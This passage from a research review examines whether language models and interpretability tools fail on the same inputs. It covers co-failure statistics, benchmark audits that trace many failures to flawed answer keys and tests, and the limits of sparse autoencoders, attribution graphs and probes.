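If π is 5% and q is 20%, the rate is 8.8% for two models, 5.8% for three and almost exactly 5% for ten, after which adding more models barely lowers it. The hidden-score model has no such floor, so its prediction keeps falling toward zero as the group grows. Chen's data fit the account with a floor. The hidden-score prediction was accurate for random pairs of models, but with all 67 models included, the observed rate was about 2.5 times the prediction of a simpler version that uses one correlation for all pairs.

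As with repeated attempts by a single model, some of the 67 models may occasionally solve a problem that all of them missed. The results include only one graded outcome per model and problem, so they cannot rule this out.

### How far to trust the co-failure rates

The counts are small. With four programming failures instead of five, the rate would have been 6.3% instead of 7.9%. For competition math, the lower end of the interval is 3.0%, above the predicted 2.3%, but the prediction is also uncertain. The correlations fitted separately to each pair were mathematically incompatible, so Chen had to adjust them. This lowered the average correlation from 0.78 to 0.74, which probably made the gap look a little wider. A different statistical model, which allows more extreme shared failures, predicted 2.6%.

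The rate was no higher on the harder math set than on the easier one. It would probably have been higher if the shared failures were simply the most difficult problems, but flawed reference answers could cause shared failures at any difficulty. Chen guarded against such flaws in the programming test by keeping only problems for which a known correct solution passed the grader.

The weak models in the group do not inflate the co-failure rate, because adding any model can only lower the rate or leave it unchanged. But they do make the number 67 misleading, because a model with 3 billion parameters is unlikely to solve a problem that GPT-5.5 could not. More importantly, Chen left out versions of models designed for long reasoning, to simplify grading. Those versions might solve some of the 17 problems.

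Answer format had the largest effect. Chen asked the same science questions with and without the answer options. With the options, every question was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models. Without them, all 18 models failed the same 10 of 79 questions. For the models and questions common to both tests, average accuracy also fell, from 66% with the options to 51% without them.

Guessing explains much of this difference. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all would be wrong is less than one in a million, so at least one would almost certainly answer correctly even if none could solve the question. A low co-failure rate on a multiple-choice test with many models is therefore weak evidence that at least one model can solve each question. Shared failures show up in this format mainly when every model tends to choose the same wrong option, as may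 have happened with the six of Ding's 46 questions that all four models missed.

However, the free-response figure depends on the grading. Five language models compared each answer with the reference answer and decided by majority vote whether it was correct. All 18 models would have failed 3 questions if one judge's approval had been enough, and 19 if all five judges had to approve. Removing the options can also leave a question with more than one defensible answer. On the other hand, Chen could use only the 79 questions that all 18 models had answered completely. The models did worse on the excluded questions, so the rate of shared failure would probably have been higher on the full set.

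### When some model is right

On most inputs that the best model misses, another model has the right answer. Using that answer is difficult because it requires knowing which model to trust on each input. On 98.4% of the questions on Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right. The best single model scored 90.5%, and a majority vote scored 84.3%.

Manrique and colleagues attribute the poor result of voting to shared errors. Differences in ability probably also contributed, since the weakest models scored below 60% and their votes counted as much as the best model's. In Chen's tests, too, a vote among three models usually did worse than the best of the three. When Chen matched models for accuracy, combining answers from three different models beat combining three answers from the single best model by an average of 2.7 points.

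Chen also trained software to send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. On a mix of easier benchmarks, the first version scored 90.6%, while always using the best model scored 90.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Three more elaborate versions did no better. The wording of a question apparently carries little information about which model will get it right.

### A single scale of difficulty

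Shared failures raise the question of whether one difficulty ranking can serve for all models. Item response theory, the statistical method that Kordi and colleagues used to rank benchmark items, assumes that it can. The two-parameter version of the formula also gives each item a discrimination:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones. If an item has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, models with abilities of 0 and 2 have 12% and 88% chances of answering correctly. If the discrimination is 0.5, their chances are 38% and 62%. Real items vary widely in discrimination. For example, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found roughly tenfold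 differences within each of eight safety benchmarks.

The formula assumes that a single number, the model's ability, captures everything about a model that affects its answers. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that it also assumes answers are independent once ability is known. Under these assumptions, results on two items can be correlated only because stronger models do better on both, and if two models fail the same item, the reason is the item's difficulty rather than a quirk the models share.

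Difficulty alone can produce a substantial error correlation. Suppose that 22% of items are hard, that each model independently fails 46% of these, and that no model fails the rest. Each model then has an error rate of about 10%, and any two fail together on about 4.6% of items. These figures match those for the two models with a correlation of 0.4. Yet ten such models would all fail on only about 1 item in 10,000. A correlation between two models therefore does not show whether they share a blind spot.

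Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether a single scale could describe 24 models by looking for questions that the models tended to get right or wrong together for reasons other than overall skill. The largest such pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Once Ali allowed for this, only a marginal pattern remained. On that test, a single scale described the models fairly well.

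The BERT and GPT comparisons fit the assumption less well, because the larger or newer model did worse on some inputs. A negative discrimination can describe an item on which stronger models generally do worse, but not one that is hard for only one family of models. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) handles such cases by giving every model and item a position on a map. A model's chance of answering an item correctly falls with its distance from the item, whatever the model's overall ability.

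Translation can also change which items are hardest. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fitted the two-parameter formula to different language versions of the same benchmarks. The difficulty rankings correlated at only about 0.47 on average between languages, and the discriminations agreed even less. Estimates within one language were stable, so noise does not explain the difference. An item's difficulty therefore depends partly on its wording.

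*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an item's estimated difficulty becomes unstable when its discrimination is close to zero, because the calculation divides by the discrimination. College mathematics and abstract algebra were among the subjects with the lowest average discrimination.

Questions that every model fails are the hardest to place on a difficulty scale. Manrique and colleagues fitted the two-parameter formula to their 15 models, and the estimated abilities ranked the models almost exactly as accuracy did. But if no model answers a question correctly, the formula fits equally well with any difficulty well above the best model's ability. The five questions that all 15 models missed could therefore be slightly too hard for these models, far too hard, or impossible to answer as written.

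## What the remaining failures turn out to be

Someone has to read a question to tell whether it is too hard for current models or impossible to answer as written. Since early 2025, researchers and AI developers have read the questions that strong models still miss on several well-known benchmarks. On most of these benchmarks, flawed questions or faulty grading caused more of the failures than real difficulty did. But the reviewers found no flaws in some of the hard questions, and stronger models can solve many of those.

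### Why flawed items collect among the failures

As models improve, they solve more of the hard items, but a wrong answer key stays wrong. The number of flawed items doesn't change, so they make up a growing share of the failures. Suppose that b is the share of items with bad keys, that e is a model's error rate on sound items, and that the model fails every item with a bad key. Then

share of failures due to bad keys = b / (b + (1 − b)e)

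The table uses a benchmark with 3% bad keys.

| Model's error rate on sound items | Recorded score | Share of recorded failures due to bad keys |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78% | 13% |
| 5% | 92% | 38% |
| 1% | 96% | 76% |
| 0% | 97% | 100% |

For similar reasons, mislabeled examples collect in the hard-to-learn region of a data map, and wrong answer keys may explain part of the co-failure rate that remains no matter how many models a researcher adds.

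In practice, a model doesn't fail every flawed item. It may make the same mistake as the person who wrote the answer key, read an ambiguous question the way its author meant it, or have seen the answer in training. If the model in the third row matched half the bad keys, they would account for 61% of its failures instead of 76%.

### Older benchmarks

Many researchers had stopped using older benchmarks once the best models scored around 95%, assuming the remaining errors were mostly label noise. Vendrow and colleagues tested that assumption on questions from fifteen of these benchmarks. They corrected wrong labels, removed badly written questions, and counted how many errors the leading models of January 2025 still made.

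More than half of the errors disappeared on eight of the fourteen benchmarks where the counts could be compared. The share ranged from 93% on a set of simple word problems to zero on two computer-generated logic tests. Removing 26 of 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, reduced the average number of errors per model from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of the failures there were real.

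Some of the real failures were common to many models. In one question, stirring coffee with a pen turns out to be a bad idea because "it" got full of ink. Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. Other failures affected only a few models. When asked which of two events happened second, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two other models named the first event more than 85% of the time, while some models had no trouble with this wording. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up a number that was already whole. For example, it correctly calculated that a school needed 737 buses, then answered 738.

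Cleaning a benchmark can also introduce errors. Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their math questions with an earlier expert review and disagreed on one, where an expert had accidentally replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

### Coding tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems. A model is given a bug description and the unfixed code, and hidden tests check the fix it writes. OpenAI had already cleaned the set in 2024, when three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems and OpenAI kept the best 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

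OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found that 82 of the problems (59.4%) had material flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very able programmer.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a working fix fails if it uses any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description leaves out. For example, one task's tests cover three bug reports, but its description covers only one.

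A model that failed those 82 problems and solved everything else would score 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% record. But models pass some flawed problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later release of the software had added it. When OpenAI probed models from three developers, all could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. A flawed problem can therefore go from unsolved to solved because a model has seen the answer, with no gain in ability.

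OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. Yet the best models' pass rate had reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. One reason is that some tests check too little to catch an incomplete fix.

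### Six physics benchmarks

When a model's answer did not match the reference, Ansari and colleagues had physicists decide whether the item was flawed, the grader had rejected a correct answer, or the model was wrong. In one grading error, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the grading software gave it no credit because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is the same quantity. In one flawed item, the reference answer was −√2, although the algebra in the reference solution leads to 2 − √2.

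The table gives their counts, along with GPT-5.6 Sol's average score before and after they corrected the grading and repaired or removed flawed items.

| Benchmark | Flawed item | Grading error | Model error | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (physics) | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
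| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | not available | 2 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 21 | not available | 5 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

Only 19 of these 308 cases (6%) were model errors. However, the scores before and after the audit cover different questions. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the auditors reviewed 98 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in up to five attempts, and removed 86 of them. Before the audit, the model averaged about 95 correct answers out of 202. If those correct answers were all on the 116 questions that remained, removing the 86 questions would alone have raised its score to 82%. The higher score therefore depends almost entirely on whether those 86 questions were flawed.

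The reviewers could have been too generous to the model, because on the first four benchmarks in the table they saw its answer and an AI-written preliminary review before deciding. Two reviewers labeled 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56. In most of these disagreements, they differed only on whether to blame the item or the grader. In 22 cases, one reviewer blamed the model and the other did not, which is a large number compared with the 12 model errors in the final count for these benchmarks. But even if all 22 were counted as model errors, the model would be at fault in at most 34 of the 250 reviewed questions, or 14%.

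On CritPt, a set of research-level problems, most of the gain came from changing how answers were checked. The official solutions are not public, so the auditors worked out their own. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% against those solutions on 56 problems, before anyone had repaired the problems' wording. The auditors were allowed to use AI tools, so some of their solutions could contain the same mistakes as the model's. A separate review by Anthropic gives some support to the result. Ansari and colleagues report that Anthropic obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt problems and that its Fable 5.1 model scored 88.4% on the corrected version.

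After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol still gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts on 45 of the 462 questions. It made some mistakes in all four attempts. In one problem, it correctly found three factors, 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals instead of the factors. In another, it assumed that the fragments of an exploding projectile had to land at the same time. On a question about superconductivity, it overlooked a special case that the question allows, in which electrons cannot move between sites. The model mostly used the relevant physics but did not check that it was answering the question as written. Ansari and colleagues analyzed these repeated mistakes for only one model, so other models may not make them.

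### What an audit of failures leaves out

An audit that covers only failures finds the flawed questions that lower a model's score but misses those that raise it, and there can be many of these. Reviewers checked all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers the physics of materials, and found flaws in 30. Before the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 30.5 correct answers. At most 20 of those could be on sound questions, so the grader accepted its answers on at least a third of the flawed ones.

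This kind of audit can also raise a model's score but not lower it, because no one checks whether the answers that passed are correct. This matters most for coding benchmarks, where weak tests accept incomplete fixes. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, human reviewers most often chose weak tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while OpenAI's AI-assisted review chose them for 4.1%. Auditors could measure both wrong passes and wrong failures by also reviewing a random sample of the items that models pass.

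Builders of new benchmarks face a related problem if they keep only the questions that current models fail. A question with a wrong answer key is more likely to pass this filter than a sound one, so filtering raises the proportion of flawed questions in the benchmark.

### Hard items that pass inspection

Inspection sometimes confirms that a question is sound. *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models, with 1 to 30 billion parameters, on 3,173 multiple-choice questions about the regions of France. On 190 of the questions, at most three models were right. If the models had guessed among the four options other than "I don't know", about eight would have been right on each, so something in these questions led models to wrong answers. Volunteers researched all 190, confirmed 149 and rejected 41, typically because official statistics conflicted or more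 than one answer was defensible.

The share of flawed questions, 22%, is much lower than in the SWE-bench Verified and physics audits. One likely reason is that the models were small and failed many sound questions, so bad answer keys explain a smaller share of their failures, as in the first row of the earlier table. Flaws were still more common among the failures than in an earlier check of 1,092 questions that did not depend on the models' results. In that check, the volunteers judged 7% incorrect and were uncertain about another 4%.

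Larger models can answer at least some of the 149 confirmed questions. These questions belong to a group of 937 hard questions on which no small model got more than 41% right. Gemini 3.8 Flash got about 89% of the group right, so it must have answered at least 44 of the 149 correctly, even if it got all the other hard questions right. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues point out that an earlier Gemini model wrote the questions, which may have given Gemini 3.8 Flash an advantage. GLM-5.3, from a different developer, got 68.5% of the hard group right.

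Checks of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, found both sound and flawed problems. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, an October 2025 report by Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, found that 57% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. The share that GPT-5 had solved at least once rose from 29% after one attempt to 46% after 32, but the last doubling of attempts added only 1.5 percentage points, so the model seemed to be nearing the limit of its ability.

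Some of that limit came from errors in the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a review completed in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, and Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12. The other 203 passed unchanged, so many of the problems were both very hard and sound.

A smaller share of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam passed without changes. FutureHouse, a research organization whose audit Ansari and colleagues cite, judged about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong. Reviewers who later checked all 2,500 questions confirmed 668 as written, confirmed 1,143 after correcting them, and left 689 as uncertain.

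### Hard items that models later solved

FrontierMath's hardest section, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. In 2025 the best model solved 6.3% of them and most leading models solved none, according to the website AI World. Later that year GPT-5 Pro solved 13%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* notes that in both of its runs, GPT-5 Pro solved a problem no other model had ever solved. Some recorded failures were due to errors in the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January 2026 the grader for one problem was found to be faulty, and re-grading showed that models including GPT-5.2 Pro had solved it. The June review corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7.

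OpenAI's models may have an advantage on Tier 4 of FrontierMath. The company funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems used in the 2025 tests, along with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20, so success on those is better evidence of ability.

The corrected CritPt problems show a similar gap between stronger and weaker models. Given four attempts at each problem, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94% of them, Kimi K3 solved 81%, and Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model that had no tools, solved 44%. At least half of the problems are therefore sound ones that GPT-5.6 Sol solved and Qwen3.8-27B did not.

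The gains are larger over a longer period. The best reported accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 6.2% when the set first appeared. Vendrow and colleagues note that the best accuracy was above 90% by early 2025.

AI has also solved research problems that no person had solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that some of the first were posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Ansari and colleagues cite other cases in which AI helped settle longstanding conjectures.

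Models have kept failing some much easier items for longer. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly failed one grade-school problem in GSM8K, a 2021 benchmark. The problem is something of a trick question, and people get it wrong too.

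## Whether larger analysis tools fail on the same inputs as smaller ones

Researchers can check that a question is sound by reading it, but to find out what a model computed when it got the question wrong, they use tools that analyze the model's activations. These tools also fail on some inputs, and researchers have built larger versions of some tools to see whether the failures go away.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

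A sparse autoencoder works on one token at a time. Let x be the list of activations for one token at one layer of a model. In Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, this list has 3,584 numbers. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list f, which holds one number for each feature, and then turns f back into an approximation of x:

f = σ(W₁(x − b₁) + b₂)

x̂ = W₂f + b₁

The autoencoder learns the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ during training. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, so the second line adds up the features' directions, weighted by their strengths in f. The function σ sets most of f to zero. In a TopK autoencoder it keeps only the k largest values, and in a JumpReLU autoencoder it keeps each value that exceeds a learned threshold. The reconstruction error for the token and its size are:

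error = x − x̂

error size = ‖x − x̂‖², the sum of the squared entries

If the activation x were just (3, 4) and the autoencoder produced (3, 3), the error would be (0, 1). The squared length of the error would be 1, compared with 25 for the activation.

Even large autoencoders make substantial errors in practice. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at one point in the network with the output of an autoencoder that had 16 million features. The altered model predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The paper also cites a finding that although Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, an autoencoder with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

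### The same tokens at every size

The main evidence on whether larger autoencoders fail on the same inputs comes from *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024). The researchers used publicly released autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped roughly the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations.

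They first trained a linear probe to predict the size of an autoencoder's error on a token from the model's activation, using 150,000 activations for training and the other 97,000 for testing. They report that the probe explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in error size across models, layers and autoencoders, although it did worse in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as which token it was or how large its activation was, did much worse. The activation therefore contains information about how hard a token is to reconstruct, so the autoencoder's failures are not random.

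They then compared autoencoders of different sizes at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, all using about 60 features per token. For each pair, they multiplied the smaller autoencoder's error on every token by a single constant and checked how well the result matched the larger one's error. The match was close, though it weakened as the size difference grew. Larger autoencoders mostly had high error on the same tokens in the same contexts as smaller ones.

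This is evidence that hard inputs stay hard relative to other inputs, even if the larger tool makes smaller errors on all of them. For example, if a small autoencoder's errors on three tokens are 10, 20 and 40 and a large one's are 6, 12 and 24, the two sets of errors are perfectly correlated, even though the large one's are 40% lower on every token.

The token-by-token result covers one layer of one model and one family of autoencoders, so it may not hold elsewhere. It also depends on squared errors, which a few extreme tokens can dominate. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) found a few tokens with unusually large activations in each layer of the same Gemma models, and excluded the extremes so they would not distort the averages. If such tokens have large errors at every autoencoder size, they could make errors look more similar across sizes than they are for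 ordinary tokens.

### Linear and nonlinear error

More features will help with some errors and perhaps not with others. Suppose the autoencoder has no feature for a particular borough. The missing part of the activation then points in a fixed direction, and a linear formula can estimate its strength from the activation. A larger autoencoder could learn that direction as a new feature. Engels and colleagues therefore looked for the matrix M that best predicts the error from the activation, and split the error in two:

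linear error = Mx

nonlinear error = (x − x̂) − Mx

The linear part accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder, with a smaller share in larger ones. The total error also shrank as autoencoders got larger. In the middle layers, these two trends offset each other, so the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. The example below uses invented numbers to show how this can happen.

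| | Smaller autoencoder | Larger autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in the activations left unexplained | 30% | 20% |
| Share of that error a linear formula predicts | 50% | 25% |
| Linear error | 15% | 5% |
| Nonlinear error | 15% | 15% |

If the pattern continued, adding features could remove at most the remaining 5%, and the unexplained share would never fall below 15%, which would be a form of absolute persistence.

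Other tests suggest that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ. The researchers trained new autoencoders on each part alone. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of it unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and learned features somewhat harder to interpret. Nonlinear error still affects the model's predictions. When the researchers added either part back to the reconstruction, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size.

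However, the floor is a hypothesis. Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant only in middle layers, and only when the number of active features per token was fixed. In the other layers they checked, it fell somewhat as the autoencoders grew. It also fell when an autoencoder could use more features per token, although a sum of many features is harder to interpret.

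### Attempts to lower the error

Engels and colleagues tried two ways to reduce nonlinear error without adding features. A slower search for the best combination of existing features cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Using the outputs of autoencoders from earlier parts of the model worked better, predicting 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error.

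O'Neill and colleagues instead trained autoencoders only on medical text, using layer 20 of Gemma 2 and about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than general-purpose autoencoders. When the researchers repeated the split into linear and nonlinear error, the remaining error was smaller, but a larger share of it was nonlinear. Much of what a general autoencoder misses in medical text is therefore learnable, but specialization did not remove the part of the error that Engels and colleagues suspected would remain.

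Zaher and colleagues looked for the floor directly, using 844 autoencoders that covered all 68 layers of the two Gemma 2 models. Their starting point was a formula that OpenAI researchers had fitted at one layer of GPT-4:

average error = A × n^(−α) + B

Here n is the number of features, and B is the error that remains however large n becomes. A sets the size of the removable error, and α sets how fast it falls as n grows. At the α of 0.181 measured for GPT-4, using ten times as many features removes only about a third of the removable error.

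The researchers could estimate B at only six layers because most layers had autoencoders of just two sizes. As with repeated attempts at a problem, a curve that levels off is hard to distinguish from one that falls slowly unless the measurements cover a wide range. At those six layers, B was higher where the activations formed a more complicated, more curved shape. An autoencoder adds up a few straight directions, so it can fit a flat surface exactly but not a curved one. But each model had only three such layers, so ranking them by B and by the complexity of the shape could fairly easily give the same order by chance.

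Zaher and colleagues tested whether curvature explains the error floor, using 150 artificial datasets whose curvature they could set. The autoencoders reconstructed flat data almost perfectly. On curved data, curvature alone explained 51% of the variation in error at the largest autoencoder size. The researchers leave open whether the error floor in real models would remain with an unlimited number of features. They averaged the errors over tokens, so their results identify hard layers rather than hard inputs.

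Some tokens are hard only for a particular autoencoder design. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compared standard autoencoders with a design that scores features by the direction of the activation and ignores its length. The two explained the same share of the variance on average, but the standard autoencoder failed on the quarter of tokens with the largest activations. So did a standard autoencoder that other researchers had trained, which scored −136 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always outputting the average activation. The new design stayed above zero on these tokens. Two autoencoders can therefore fail on the same tokens because they share a flaw, as two models can.

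None of these newer experiments repeats the token-by-token comparison across sizes. They show that researchers can lower the error, but not whether the same tokens remain hardest.

### Why a small error is not an explanation

An autoencoder can have a small total error and still miss most of the content of an activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains how this happens when one direction holds most of the variance. If that direction holds 90% of the variance and the autoencoder reproduces it perfectly, a total error of 2% is an error of 20% on everything else.

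A sparse autoencoder can reproduce activations without finding the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Three of the four types of autoencoder tested explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with one finding only 3. The fourth type, TopK, found nearly all of the features in this test, but only 43% in a more realistic one where some features were much more common than others. In that second test, all four types mainly recovered the common features, so an analysis would be most likely to miss rare ones.

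*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) gave one autoencoder the true features of an artificial dataset. When the limit on active features was too low, autoencoders that had learned jumbled mixtures of features had smaller reconstruction errors than the correct one, so a researcher who chose between them by that measure would pick the wrong one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites work in which probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which had learned nothing. Before calling an input easy for a tool, a researcher therefore needs evidence that the tool's explanation is right, such as a correct prediction based on it.

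### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is an attempt at such an explanation. It traces how features influence one another and the model's output on one prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made these graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained 30 million features to stand in for the model's neurons, using the method from *Circuit Tracing* (Transformer Circuits Thread). The replacement is imperfect, so they added error nodes for each prompt to make up the difference. Researchers cannot interpret these nodes, but they can see how much of the computation passes through them. The team then removed the parts of each graph that had little influence on the answer and grouped related features by hand.

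In one prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a path from features for Dallas, through features for Texas, to features that make "Austin" a more likely answer. To check this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones inside the original model, and its answer changed to "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route was only part of the computation.

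Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave what they judged to be satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The researchers warn that the method would quite likely miss an important safety-relevant computation, so finding no problem is only weak evidence that none exists.

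We also can't tell from a single percentage whether the other three quarters would remain unexplained with a larger set of features. To test this, researchers would need to make graphs for the same prompts using feature sets of several sizes, then have people judge the graphs without knowing which set each one came from.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found one reason attribution graphs can be fragile. A TopK autoencoder keeps only its highest-scoring features, so a tiny change in scores can replace one feature with another. Suppose it keeps two features, and the top three score 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. If the third score rises to 3.1, that feature's output jumps from zero to 3.1 and the second feature's output drops from 3.0 to zero. A standard attribution graph holds the set of selected features fixed, so it misses both jumps.

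Li removed one feature at a time at one layer of small Pythia language models, with 70 million or 160 million parameters. The set of features selected at the next layer changed in 74% to 89% of cases. On one pair of autoencoders, the standard graph's predictions had a median error of 0.739, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. Selecting the features again after each predicted change cut the error to 0.121. Most of the problem came from the TopK rule, which keeps only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features. With autoencoders that keep every positive score, the standard graph's error was 0.075.

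The corrected graph predicted features better than the standard graph but predicted behavior worse. On a test of whether the model prefers the right verb form, the corrected graph's error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. The jumps in the features were larger than the change in the model's activations because changes in the reconstruction error canceled part of those jumps.

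Graphs also depend on the autoencoder's random seed. Li trained autoencoders from six seeds and rewrote the features of one as combinations of another's. These combinations reproduced 85% of a graph when they drew on all the other autoencoder's features, but only 47% when they drew on just the selected ones. Most of the missing part belonged to features that had narrowly missed selection. A prompt that one graph fails to explain may therefore be hard only for that autoencoder, just as a single failed run is weak evidence that a problem is hard for a model.

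Other work has found more stability. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) made graphs of how a model represents concepts such as toxicity and sentiment in 100 prompts. The graphs differed from prompt to prompt but shared a core of features that appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature would. In *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), which reworded questions in several ways, the replacement models' accuracy stayed within 4.7 percentage points of the original models' under every rewording. Even a stable attribution graph is incomplete, however, because it records how strongly one part influenced another but not what function that part computed, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out.

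### Probes on different models

Probes are simpler than autoencoders and graphs, and they can detect facts that a model does not express in its answer. Probes on two models might therefore make fewer of the same mistakes than the models' answers do. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, using 15 open models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They asked each model whether claims from five datasets were true, compared its yes-or-no answer with the output of a probe on its final layer, and counted how often two models both accepted the same false claim.

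The models accepted far more claims than the probes did, so the researchers adjusted the threshold for the models' answers until both methods accepted the same number. They then used the formula for joint errors to calculate how much of the overlap between the two methods' errors would be expected from the error rates alone and how much was due to correlated errors.

| | Models' answers | Probes |
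|---|---|---|
| False claims that both accepted | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Expected if errors were unrelated | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlated errors | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Error correlation | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The probes reduced shared errors by 4.2 percentage points, and nearly all of that drop, 3.9 points, came from their greater accuracy. Their errors were at least as correlated between the two models as the errors in the models' answers. A second type of probe reduced shared errors by a similar amount, but its errors were clearly more correlated. Using probes therefore left fewer hard claims, but the two models' probes still tended to fail on the same ones.

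The comparison favors the probes because they were trained on labeled claims, while the models answered without any training on the task. The probes halved the shared errors on a dataset of common misconceptions but made no real difference on simple factual statements. The researchers also turned off written reasoning in the models that offered it, so the results may not hold for models that reason before they answer.

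Some shared errors also became harder to notice. If a model accepts both "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and its opposite, a developer can spot the contradiction without knowing which claim is true. On three of the datasets, in between 23% and 73% of the probes' shared errors, both probes accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which leaves no contradiction to find. This was true of at most 5% of shared errors in the models' unadjusted answers. The difference is partly because the probes had trained on both claims in each pair, which encourages consistent verdicts.

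Shared errors could still be detected, however. Among claims that both probes had accepted, a more accurate type of probe was good at ranking the false ones as more suspicious. Using this probe was the best remedy, and worked better than looking for patterns across the two models.

### Tools compared with reading the transcript

Even an accurate tool may add little to what a researcher can learn by reading the conversation. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic. An AI agent searched for unexpected behavior in a model's responses, then edited the prompt to see what caused it. The agent collected 30 responses per prompt and ran 5 to 15 experiments per behavior. In one case, Gemma made a coding error because two parameters had misleading names.

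These experiments supplied questions with known answers. A second agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and estimated whether a particular edit would change the behavior. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle (which answers questions about activations in words), or a natural-language autoencoder (which describes activations in words).

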